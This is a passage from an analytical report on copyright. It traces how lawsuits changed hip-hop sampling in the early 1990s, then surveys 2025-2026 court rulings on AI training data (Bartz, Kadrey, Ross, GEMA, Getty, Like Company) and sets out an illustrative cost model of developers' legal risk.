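The largest of these was gangsta rap. In December 1992 Dr. Dre, formerly of N.W.A., released *The Chronic*, which popularised G-funk, a slower and smoother style built around synthesizers and live instruments. He had started moving towards that style by 1990, when he produced Above the Law's "Murder Rap", which puts a sliding synthesizer siren in the foreground. In the same year he co-produced N.W.A.'s "100 Miles and Runnin'", a collage of 17 samples that included the Funkadelic guitar later at issue in *Bridgeport*. Dre also had a musical reason to like re-recording old parts, since it let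 him control each instrument separately.

Other artists followed the fashion. Public Enemy's "I Stand Accused" (1994) has a slow tempo, a sung hook and only four samples, one of them from an Ohio Players record that gangsta rap producers loved. Sewell argues that Public Enemy kept their old style despite using fewer samples, and that critics found them dated because they hadn't changed it. McLeish instead hears a group trying to keep up with the West Coast. If she is right, some of the decline in Public Enemy's sample count reflects a change in taste.

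Taste and legal risk were related. G-funk was easier to clear than a Public Enemy collage, which may be part of why labels and producers embraced it. Nobody can tell from the charts how popular it would have become if samples had stayed free. The counts by Sewell, McLeish and Saúde also lack a comparison group of similar music unaffected by the lawsuits, since every American producer faced the same legal climate. Watson came closest to providing one by comparing artists with each other, and found the largest decline among the most prominent. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, because a star is more worth suing, but so could stars adopting new styles first.

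In *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner*, a 2023 article based on her thesis, McLeish concludes that the ruling may not have been the only cause but "played an important role". This seems right for the lawsuits as a whole. The case that Duffy's opinion had a large effect by itself is weaker, because the groups with the most to lose had already begun to retreat from sampling.

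### When permission is no longer needed

Expiring copyrights are a cleaner way to study how the need for permission affects reuse, because the law fixes the date a song enters the public domain regardless of musical fashion. *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation* (Didwania, 2016) uses a music-sampling database to trace how often later musicians drew on songs from the early twentieth century. Its regressions compare each song with itself before and after its copyright expired, and adjust for how common reuse was in each year. Didwania estimated that musicians use a protected song about 25 to 50% as often as they would if it were in the public domain.

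As a check, Didwania tested false copyright expiry dates two, five and ten years before and after the real ones. None had a significant effect, which suggests that reuse rose when the copyrights actually expired. The published version, Didwania (2018), states the result as "less than half as often".

The estimate supports the claim that copyright restrains reuse, but it does not measure the effect of the 1991 ruling. It covers the whole burden of protection, including finding the owner, paying and sometimes being refused, whereas the ruling only made it riskier to sample without permission. Hip-hop producers of the period also relied mainly on funk and soul records whose copyrights were nowhere near expiring. The ratio may overstate how much reuse copyright prevents, because a musician who chooses a free song over a protected one widens the gap between the two groups without changing the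 total amount of borrowing.

Copyright owners may not always gain when artists sample less. Schuster, Mitchell and Brown (2019), in *Sampling Increases Music Sales*, identified the songs sampled in hits on Billboard's year-end charts for 2006 to 2015 and compared their sales before and after the new song came out. Sales of the older songs rose, a result statistically significant at the 99.99% level. The increase tended to be larger if the new song used the older one's lyrics or used the sample throughout. They recommend that music companies let others sample for free, as advertising, and that courts adopt a limited presumption that sampling is fair use.

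Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A year-end hit gives an old song far more exposure than an ordinary release would, so the average sample probably sells fewer extra copies of the original. Labels also routinely cleared samples by this period, so the owners of most songs in the study had agreed to the sampling. Owners who refused may have had reason to expect less benefit. Nor does a rise in sales show that free sampling would earn owners more than licensing, since an owner who grants a licence can collect the fee as well as the income from extra sales. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that a sample takes customers away from the original.

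### Fewer sources, used more heavily

Producers replaced some samples with interpolations (replayed passages), which were easier to clear. In McLeish's set, the share of songs with an interpolation was around 40% until 1992 and rose to 60% in 1993. The average song had 1.9 fewer samples in 1993 than in 1990 and about 0.5 more interpolations, so interpolations made up for roughly a quarter of the lost samples. Snoop Doggy Dogg's "Who Am I (What's My Name?)" (1993), which Dre produced, has two samples and seven interpolations, including a hook adapted from George Clinton's "Atomic Dog".

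Counting both kinds of borrowing, the average hip-hop song contained about 3.8 borrowed passages in 1988, 5.2 in 1990 and 3.8 again in 1993. Although the amount of borrowing was about the same in 1993 as in 1988, what producers borrowed and how they used it were quite different.

Surface samples fell the most, from 26% of all samples in McLeish's set in 1990 to 7.38% in 1993, or from a little over one per song to about one in every five songs. This drop accounts for half of the total decline in samples over those years. It is what one would expect if producers were economising on clearance, because a single horn hit needs clearing just as a loop does but contributes far less music.

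Structural samples grew from 44% to 59% of the total over the same period. Producers increasingly preferred loops of a full band, which listeners recognise more easily than a drum part alone. They also got more use out of each lyric sample. Phrases used once dropped from 21% of all samples in 1988 to 3% in 1993, while phrases repeated throughout a song rose from 19% to 30%. Dre's "Let Me Ride" combines several of these habits by looping Parliament's "Mothership Connection" and having singers perform part of that song's chorus as its own hook.

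Watson found that the range of music being reused also narrowed after 1991. Together with the sales study, this suggests that clearance favoured the samples most useful to owners. A long, recognisable loop can send listeners back to the original, but a half-second fragment buried in a collage does not promote it.

Sampling declined more for some artists than for others. Biz Markie went from 12 samples on the album that got him sued to four on the next one. DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince had used only two samples in their 1988 hit "Parents Just Don't Understand" and used one in "I'm Looking for the One" (1993). A pop-rap producer who built songs on one loop could carry on much as before by clearing that loop, but the Bomb Squad, Public Enemy's production team, could not clear 20 samples a song and still make the same kind of record. Dense collage lasted longer on the West Coast. In 1991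 and 1992 the songs with the most samples in McLeish's set came from the West Coast acts Yo-Yo and Cypress Hill, who continued the style after its East Coast pioneers had cut back. By 1993 it had disappeared from the charts there too.

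## AI copyright rulings and the conduct each made costly

A court can object to how an AI developer obtained a book, to training on the book, to passages the model has memorised, or to what the model shows its users. Between June 2025 and November 2026, judges in the United States, Britain and Germany ruled on all of these, and they penalised different conduct in different cases. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) surveyed the American cases up to 5 November and found that whether companies may train on copyrighted work was still an open question.

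### Anthropic's pirated library

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that Anthropic's pirated library was not. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" because Anthropic used the books to teach a model to write new text and did not republish them. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that the case would be different if they had. He rejected their argument that Claude would flood the market with competing books, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

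Scanning print books was also fair use. Anthropic threw the paper away afterwards, so each digital copy replaced one paper copy it had bought, and it did not share the scans outside the company.

Alsup ruled that fair use did not cover Anthropic's pirated library. Anthropic had kept the downloaded books even after deciding not to train on some of them, so he concluded that it was building a permanent, general-purpose library without paying. Buying some of the same titles later did not excuse the downloads. He also doubted that a company could ever justify downloading books from a pirate site when it could have bought them, even if it used them only for training. On this reasoning, a developer could lawfully buy a used paperback, scan it and train on the text, but might owe damages for downloading the same text from LibGen.

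The ruling exposed Anthropic to much larger damages in July 2025, when Alsup allowed the three authors to represent a class, a large group of people with similar claims. The class covered only books that had a standard identifying number and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Applying these conditions and removing duplicate files reduced more than seven million downloads to 482,460 works. At the maximum for wilful infringement, damages would have exceeded $70 billion. Anthropic agreed to settle in August.

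### What the $1.5 billion bought

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that she overruled all 53 objections. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. That per-work amount is about four times the ordinary statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic pays in four instalments, the first of $300 million in October 2025 and the last due in September 2027. Silicon Canals also reports that authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by April.

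Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, according to the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation. The duty covers files, so Anthropic does not have to withdraw or retrain any model. The settlement frees the company only from claims over acquiring, keeping and using the listed works before 25 August 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*. It grants no licence for future training and does not cover Claude's outputs.

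The $3,000 is payment for piracy, though news reports often describe it as payment for training. The Associated Press (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic would pay authors after "using pirated copies of their works to train its Claude chatbot". Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, and the claims heading for trial concerned the pirated copies. The $3,000 is also a poor guide to what a training licence is worth, since on Alsup's reasoning a developer can train on a book for the cost of buying and scanning it.

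The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review the fair use ruling, which therefore binds no other judge.

### Meta's win and the theory of market dilution

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Chhabria granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on the claim that this copying infringed their rights.

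The authors claimed two kinds of market harm. The first was that Llama could reproduce their books, but Meta had taken steps to prevent this, and in tests nobody could get the model to produce more than 50 words from any of them. The second was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular. Every fair use deprives the owner of the fee the copier would otherwise have paid, so if that loss counted, the market factor would always favour the owner.

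Judge Chhabria thought the plaintiffs could have won with a third argument, market dilution, which they barely made. Under this theory, a model trained on books can produce so many competing books that readers buy fewer of the originals, even if no output copies any one of them. He expected the harm to vary by type of work. Many machine-written mysteries probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, but he ruled for Meta because these plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution.

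Alsup had dismissed much the same argument by comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria criticised the comparison because teaching children to write doesn't let one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. Chhabria's argument is stronger, because the statute refers to the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of" the work, and the ability to generate books in bulk plainly bears on that. But dilution is a new theory, and courts have usually counted only harm from copies or close substitutes. It is also hard to prove, because an author has to show both that sales fell because of AI-written books and that copying protected books made the difference. If a model trained only on old or licensed books could flood the market just as well, the copying did not cause the loss.

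The ruling reduced Meta's legal risk from training only with respect to these thirteen authors, because they did not represent a class. It also showed future plaintiffs what evidence to collect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that both June 2025 decisions depended on the evidence in each case.

The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloading as a step towards training, and since he found the training highly transformative, the use of shadow libraries did not defeat its fair use defence. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that normally uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading the rest. Uploading pirated books is much harder to present as part of training a model. A developer reading both decisions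 would conclude that downloading from a shadow library is risky and that sharing the files is riskier.

### Thomson Reuters and the direct competitor

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the first American appeals court to rule on fair use and AI training decided against the developer. Ross was building a search engine to compete with Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors add short summaries of points of law, called headnotes, to court opinions. Ross needed examples of legal questions paired with good and bad answers. Its contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos containing such examples and based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

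Ross's software answered questions with passages from about ten million public-domain judicial opinions and never showed anyone a headnote. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, still found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, because the questions in its contractor's memos closely resembled the headnotes and were much less like the opinions. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for the contractor's copying.

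On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that decision. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough to protect and that Ross had used them to compete directly with their owner. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. The court accepted that training was an intermediate step, which arguably made Ross's use slightly different from Westlaw's, but found the use "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported.

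The appeals court also counted harm to a market for training data, writing that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". Bibas's ruling had held that an effect on a potential market was enough, a point highlighted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to other companies for AI training, but it was using them to train its own AI search tool. The appeals court held that the lack of outside licences did not prove that no market existed.

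The Third Circuit's reasoning conflicts with Chhabria's view that counting lost training fees is circular, and with Alsup's refusal to count them. The conflict is limited, because Thomson Reuters lost customers as well as possible fees, while the authors in the California cases had shown no lost sales. Still, if other courts adopt the Third Circuit's approach, every licence an AI company buys could help later plaintiffs.

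Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the decision too broadly, as holding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court ruled on Ross's copying of a competitor's material to build a substitute for the competitor's product, and the market for training data was one consideration among several. The judges also stressed that Ross's software could not generate new expression. Lawyers nonetheless expect plaintiffs to test the reasoning against generative AI almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

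The decision made it much riskier to train on a specialist publisher's material to build a tool for the same customers. Keeping the material out of the tool's answers does not remove the risk. The ruling binds only trial courts in the Third Circuit, but these include Delaware's, where plaintiffs can sue the many AI companies incorporated there. One strict court can therefore affect the whole industry, as happened with record labels after *Bridgeport*.

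### The suits against OpenAI

The largest group of undecided American cases is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined suits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The Authors Guild sued in September 2023 and *The New York Times* that December. The defendants have asked for summary judgment, and the suits were still pending in November 2026.

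The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief against the motions in October. It argues that licensing markets for training data already exist and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. It also argues that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* undermines the older cases OpenAI relies on. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. Both pictures illustrated magazine stories about Prince, so the Court held that Warhol's new style did not make the purpose different enough.

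*Warhol* probably helps the news publishers, since a chatbot that answers questions about current events serves some of the same readers as a newspaper. It is less clear that it helps novelists, because Alsup and Chhabria both ruled after *Warhol* and still found that training a language model had a very different purpose from reading a book.

Stein's eventual ruling could also cover whether ChatGPT's answers infringe copyright, which the California cases left out. In October 2025 he refused to dismiss the authors' claim that they do. Their examples included a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and ideas for a sequel, and Stein found that a reasonable jury could consider such answers substantially similar to the books. He did not decide whether the answers were fair use, but his decision means that a developer can face a claim over a summary that repeats none of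 the original's sentences.

Newer suits focus on how companies obtained the material. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026, alleging that it had scraped their sites and bypassed technical barriers. US law separately prohibits bypassing such barriers, so this claim may succeed even if the training was fair use. Mills wrote that month that the cases that will test generative AI directly were still before the courts.

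### Lyrics and recordings

Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on the lyrics of at least 500 songs and that Claude would recite them. Anthropic agreed to keep filters meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics, because the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair. She would not assume that a market for training licences existed before anyone had decided whether developers needed licences.

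Alsup's order had shown that a claim about downloading could survive even if a claim about training failed, and the publishers then took the approach that had worked for the authors. In January 2026 they filed a second suit, which accuses Anthropic of taking more than 20,000 songs from pirate sources and seeks over $3 billion.

The record companies Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from short text descriptions, in June 2024. The provision behind the *Bridgeport* dispute lets anyone imitate a recording with newly made sounds, so a generated song that merely resembles a hit does not infringe the copyright in the recording. The labels therefore have to rely mostly on the copies made for training. They later added allegations that Suno and Udio had ripped recordings from YouTube, which again shifted the argument from training to how the data was acquired.

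Several of these claims were settled before the courts hearing them ruled on fair use. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno in November. The agreements provide for new services built on licensed music. At the end of 2025, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing Udio. As in the sampling disputes of the 1980s, the parties that settled negotiated a price for the legal risk in private while the legal question remained open.

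### Whether a model contains copies

Courts in Munich and London took up the question of memorisation within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics, and the models reproduced them, sometimes with errors, when users simply asked for them. OpenAI argued that a model stores only numerical settings that reflect everything it learned, not particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they request.

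The Munich Regional Court rejected both of OpenAI's arguments. It reasoned that a copy can exist in any form, and that the model's weights contain the lyrics if simple prompts reliably reproduce them. It held that the model's answers were further infringements, and that OpenAI was responsible for them because the prompts had done so little to shape the result. The court also held that the European exception for data mining did not apply, because it covers copies made to analyse works. Storing a work in the finished model, in the court's view, goes beyond analysis and reduces the songwriters' income. The judgment was not final, and OpenAI could appeal.

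In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, over the use of its photographs. Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the model was trained in Britain. It also dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts at issue. Its remaining copyright claim relied on a law against importing infringing copies. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

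Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument that the model was an infringing copy of its photographs. She accepted that intangible software could count as an article for this purpose, but found that the model was not a copy because it had never stored the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over early versions that sometimes generated its watermark. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

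The decisions conflict less than their results make it seem. GEMA could show that the model output nine specific texts, while Getty argued about the model as a whole and had no proof that it had memorised particular photographs. Both decisions are compatible with the U.S. Copyright Office's view that weights infringe only if they retain a substantial amount of a specific work. They differ more over the law that applies once a plaintiff has proof of memorisation. In Munich, memorisation took the developer outside the exception that might have protected its training.

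The Munich ruling therefore makes it costlier to release a model that reproduces protected text, especially short texts that appear on many websites. Blocking such output may not be enough, because the court treated the version inside the model as a separate copy. The London judgment makes it safer to train a model abroad and sell it in Britain, at least until the appeal.

### The European exception after Like Company

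The Munich judges did not rule out that the data-mining exception can cover training. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court went further and applied the exception in a photographer's suit against LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's site to check whether it matched its caption. The agency's terms prohibited automated access, but the photographer had not shown that software could read and act on such a prohibition in 2021. That defence is weaker for a developer who scrapes the same site today.

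Many lawyers expected the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question in a Hungarian case, *Like Company v. Google Ireland*. Like Company, which runs news sites, says that Google trained its chatbot, Gemini, on the company's articles and also reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. When a user asks about current events, Gemini looks up web pages and bases its answer on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

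On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union before they rule, recommended that they not answer the questions about training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his reasons were that nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and that the special right EU law gives press publishers covers only online uses, which do not include training.

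Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, discusses training anyway, but warns that some of his views are provisional. He considers the copying to be reproduction in the legal sense, but sees no reason to exclude it from the data-mining exception, because he thinks it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of the works nor unreasonably harms their owners. This is the majority position that Stober and Dornis dispute, and it carries more weight now that an Advocate General has adopted it. Under this position, developers would still be bound by opt-outs.

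He was less favourable to Google on the chatbot. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the problems as answers that let readers skip the article, and scraping past a paywall. Anyone may still report the facts in a news story. If the judges agree, a developer would need to watch how closely its chatbot follows the wording of a retrieved article, and whether access to the page was lawful. Changing the training data would not help, because the chatbot fetches the article when the user asks.

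The opinion does not bind the Court, though its judges often follow such advice. A judgment was not expected until 2027 (Mondaq, 2025).

### Where liability has attached

In the table, "costlier" and "safer" describe the developer's position after each decision. Only the Third Circuit and Hamburg decisions come from appeals courts.

| Conduct | Made costlier by | Made safer by |
| --- | --- | --- |
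| How the developer obtained the copy | *Bartz*: keeping pirated books in a library, followed by a $1.5 billion settlement | *Bartz*: buying and scanning print books. *Kadrey*: downloading from shadow libraries for training, on that record. LAION (Hamburg): downloading from the open web without a machine-readable opt-out |
| Training itself | *Ross*: training a direct competitor's product on a publisher's editorial work | *Bartz* and *Kadrey*: training language models on books. Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company*: advice only, and provisional on this point |
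| Works memorised in the model | GEMA (Munich): weights that can reproduce song lyrics; not final when issued | Getty (London): a model that does not store the photographs; the judge allowed an appeal |
| Outputs | GEMA (Munich): answers that repeat lyrics. Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company*: some chatbot answers based on news articles; advice only | No decision here. In New York, Judge Stein has let a claim over summaries go ahead |

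## How liability enters a developer's decisions

A developer that wants half a million books must choose how to get them while courts still disagree about what is allowed. In a Suffolk University article, Peter Karol, a law professor there, said that settlements will come from "companies doing the math". The cost model below illustrates what that math might look like, but does not describe any company's actual reasoning.

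### An illustrative cost model

Suppose a developer wants to train on N books whose owners could claim statutory damages. Getting the books lawfully costs c per book. If the developer copies them without permission, there is a chance q that the owners discover it and sue, a chance p that a court then finds the developer liable, and a cost of d per book if it does. The expected cost of copying a book is q × p × d, so copying without permission is cheaper when

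c > q × p × d

Suppose a developer used 500,000 copyrighted books and would owe $3,000 per book if it lost in court, figures close to those in Anthropic's settlement. Suppose also that the owners have a 30% chance of discovering the use and, if they do, a 30% chance of winning. Both percentages are guesses. Expected damages are then $270 per book, or $135 million in total. If the developer names its sources, discovery is certain and expected damages rise to $900 per book, or $450 million. Disclosure therefore adds $315 million to the developer's expected damages in this example. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that fear of legal risk does discourage developers from disclosing their data.

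Copyright owners often cannot tell whether a developer used their work. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey of artists for the UK government's impact assessment, in which 22% said AI developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure. But one lawsuit can expose a whole library, so the chances of discovery for individual books are linked. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed against Anthropic in August, calls the company's mass infringement "now well-documented" and refers to another court in the same district.

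The developer in the example therefore has about a 9% chance of a $1.5 billion bill and a 91% chance of paying nothing. The expected bill is still $135 million, but a company that could not survive the large bill might pay far more than that to avoid the risk. *Market Design for AI* (2026) warns that the unpredictability of fair use may deter risk-averse firms.

### Buying a copy or buying a licence

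The lawful price, c, depends on whether the law requires a developer to buy a copy or license the work for training. A print book might cost $20, plus scanning. The best-known price for a training licence comes from a deal HarperCollins announced in November 2024. According to Publishers Weekly's *An AI Licensing Primer for Book Publishers* (2024), an unnamed company, reportedly Microsoft, agreed to pay $5,000 per title for three years' use of selected older nonfiction. The author and publisher split the fee, and authors must opt in. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* adds that the company must stop users from getting more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book, and may not scrape piracy sites.

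At those prices, 500,000 licences would cost $2.5 billion, and 500,000 print books would cost $10 million. The licence figure is rough because a price for a small, chosen set of books may not hold for 500,000.

The table shows the expected cost per book under different legal rules, assuming the courts have settled the rule. In that case, p is 1 for forbidden conduct and 0 for permitted conduct, and q stays at 0.3.

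| How the developer gets the book | Only piracy infringes, damages $3,000 | Training infringes, damages $3,000 | Training infringes, damages $30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads a pirated copy | $900 | $900 | $9,000 |
| Buys and scans a print copy | $20 | $920 | $9,020 |
| Buys a training licence | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

If only piracy infringes copyright, as Judge Alsup held, a developer has reason to buy copies of works rather than license them. Anthropic switched to buying and scanning print books before any court ruled.

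If training itself infringes, buying a $20 copy of a book does not protect the developer. But a licence is cheaper than copying and risking a lawsuit only when damages exceed about $16,700 per book. If damages were $3,000 per book, copying would still save money. Courts could easily award more than $16,700, because a developer that ignored a settled rule would struggle to deny that it infringed wilfully. At the wilful maximum of $150,000, the expected cost of copying is $45,000 per book. Damages also cover only past copying, so the developer would still need a licence to train on the book again.

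Licence prices would also change with the law. *Fair Use and Fair Price*, a law review article, argues that a plausible fair use defence helps users bargain even if they never go to court. For example, if a photographer normally charges $100, a user with a 50% chance of winning on fair use should be able to pay $50. This assumes that losing would cost the user about the normal fee. Statutory damages can be many times higher, which strengthens the owner's position. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), expects developers that seek licences early and have not pirated anything to be better placed to negotiate on the basis of market royalties rather than statutory damages.

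A developer's choice between paying for a work and copying it without permission also depends on who owns it. A newspaper that has lawyers and can catch a chatbot repeating its articles is more likely to sue, and to win, than a novelist who does not know that a developer copied her book. A developer might sensibly pay the newspaper and copy the novel without permission. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reported that OpenAI and others had signed multimillion-dollar deals with major publishers partly to avoid litigation.

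Piracy also looks cheaper once the calculation includes books that carry no statutory damages. Lee and colleagues point out that owners can claim these damages only for works they registered before the infringement began, and only about 7% of the files Anthropic downloaded counted towards its settlement. If 7% of a pirated library is eligible, the expected $270 per book in the first example becomes about $19 per download, roughly the price of a paperback. Some of the files were duplicates, which a buyer would not pay for, so the expected damages per distinct book are slightly higher than $19.

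### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is wilfulness. Courts generally call infringement wilful if the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. Suppose a developer found liable has a 90% chance of paying $3,000 per book and a 10% chance of paying the $150,000 maximum. The average award is then $17,700. With p at 0.3 and the sources named, the expected cost is $5,310 per book, or about $2.7 billion in total. The per-book cost is more than the HarperCollins licence. A modest chance of a wilfulness finding therefore matters more than any plausible change in the other numbers.

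Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially "Business-Ending" Copyright Lawsuit* argues that federal judges are reluctant to bankrupt a major company and that a jury's award would probably not be final. But a company relying on that reluctance has to be willing to wait for a judge to intervene. In July 2025, Anthropic warned of "potentially business-threatening" damages, which its lawyers had an incentive to exaggerate, and it settled the following month.

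Class certification can greatly increase the number of works covered by a lawsuit. Authors suing on their own over ten books could win at most $1.5 million, even for wilful infringement, but a class action over the same conduct can cost the developer billions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators* adds that sharing legal costs makes it much easier for copyright owners to sue.

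Copyright owners can also opt out of a class and sue for more. *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, a press release published by Eagle Country, describes a 2026 suit over nearly 500 registered works by authors who opted out of the settlement. The settlement would have paid about $1.5 million for that many works, while the maximum damages for wilful infringement are about $75 million. The suit also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Benjamin Mann as defendants, so executives may have to consider their own money as well as the company's.

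*A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists injunctions and attorney's fees among the remedies besides damages, and a court might also order a developer to destroy a model. The California Legislature paper says there seems to be no practical way to remove a particular work from a trained model, so a developer that had to remove one might need to train a new model. The paper cites an estimate that training GPT-4, which is now several years old, took $63 million and nearly 100 days of computing.

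Lost sales could cost much more than retraining. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, which is about $129 million a day. Withdrawing every model for one day would therefore cost nearly as much as the $135 million in expected damages. A total withdrawal is unlikely, since a developer could usually offer an older model. Judge Lee also refused to stop Anthropic's training on song lyrics because money could compensate for the harm. But a 1% chance of a 100-day withdrawal would roughly double the expected cost in the example.

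A developer that wins on fair use can still face other legal risks. *Position* (2026), a paper on liability for training, argues that a developer can owe damages for breaking a contract even when copyright does not protect the data. For example, a company might train a commercial product on a dataset licensed only for research. The paper also argues that fixes made after training do not erase infringement during training.

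Delay benefits the developer. Anthropic had downloaded its pirated books by July 2022 and will make its last settlement payment in September 2027. If a company's cost of capital is 15% a year, a $450 million bill due in four years is equivalent to paying about $257 million today. Fast growth also makes the bill easier to pay. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was a large sum for the company when it agreed to pay it, but is less than two weeks of its revenue at the May 2026 rate. A start-up might reasonably expect that by the time it has to pay, it will either have plenty of money or have gone out of business.

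Insurance can cover part of a loss, but policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and damages are highest when infringement is deliberate. A data broker may also indemnify a developer that buys its data, promising to cover the developer's losses, as artists do for their record labels. But a small broker could not pay a billion-dollar claim, and even with an indemnity, the developer remains liable to the copyright owner.

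Developers give indemnities as well as receive them. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued by copyright owners over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages, as long as the customers had used its built-in filters. Promises like this help sell the product, but they make the developer responsible for customers' legal bills as well as its own.

A company selling shares has to tell investors about legal risks. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Tamlin Bason told City AM (*OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*) that unresolved copyright suits threaten AI share offerings mainly because the liability is "so hard to quantify". *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reported that Anthropic's October prospectus describes the law as not "authoritatively resolved" and states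 the company's good-faith belief in fair use. Investors who cannot estimate the liability may pay less for the shares, so a lawsuit can cost a developer money before any ruling. This gives a company preparing to list a reason to settle.

### Why records help and hurt

Buying a $20 copy of a book protects a developer only if the developer can prove it used that copy. A scan of a paperback and a file from LibGen contain almost the same words, so the training text alone may not reveal its source. Invoices, scanning logs and a catalogue like Anthropic's can connect each file to a purchase. Without such records, a court could rule that the training was lawful and still hold the developer liable for how it obtained the books.

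Records can also reduce damages, because lawyers can use evidence that a developer checked its sources, respected opt-outs and removed doubtful files to argue that any infringement was not wilful. Stober and Dornis argue that a developer that is not transparent about its data can neither show good faith nor defend itself against infringement claims.

The same records can also hurt a developer in court. A list of datasets that includes LibGen proves the copying, and an email about the legal risk of using it helps to prove that the company knew. In *Grand Upright*, Judge Duffy treated the defendants' request for permission as evidence of such knowledge. Anthropic's internal doubts about training on pirated books could support either side, because they suggest that the company grew more careful but also that it understood the problem while it kept the files.

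Keeping no records is a poor way to limit liability, because large downloads leave traces on servers, engineers can testify, and a defendant claiming fair use needs evidence of its own. A company that destroys relevant records when it expects a lawsuit also risks court penalties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that courts will examine how developers delete data, and that records of user prompts and model outputs are now evidence too.

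Companies can keep legal doubts more private by raising them with their lawyers, because confidential legal advice is usually exempt from discovery. But a developer that defends itself by saying it honestly believed its training was fair use may have to disclose what its lawyers told it.

Most published advice favours keeping records. Bloomberg Government's commentary on the settlement recommends auditing where every component of the training data came from and how the company acquired it. Stober and Dornis consider documentation essential but technically difficult, so they prefer a tiered approach that balances accountability with feasibility.

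Documenting training data is an easy choice for a developer that buys its books, since the records mostly help it. If a developer already holds pirated files, auditing them could give plaintiffs a list of works to sue over. Without an audit, though, it may miss some of the files and train its next model on them.

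## Changes in what goes into training sets

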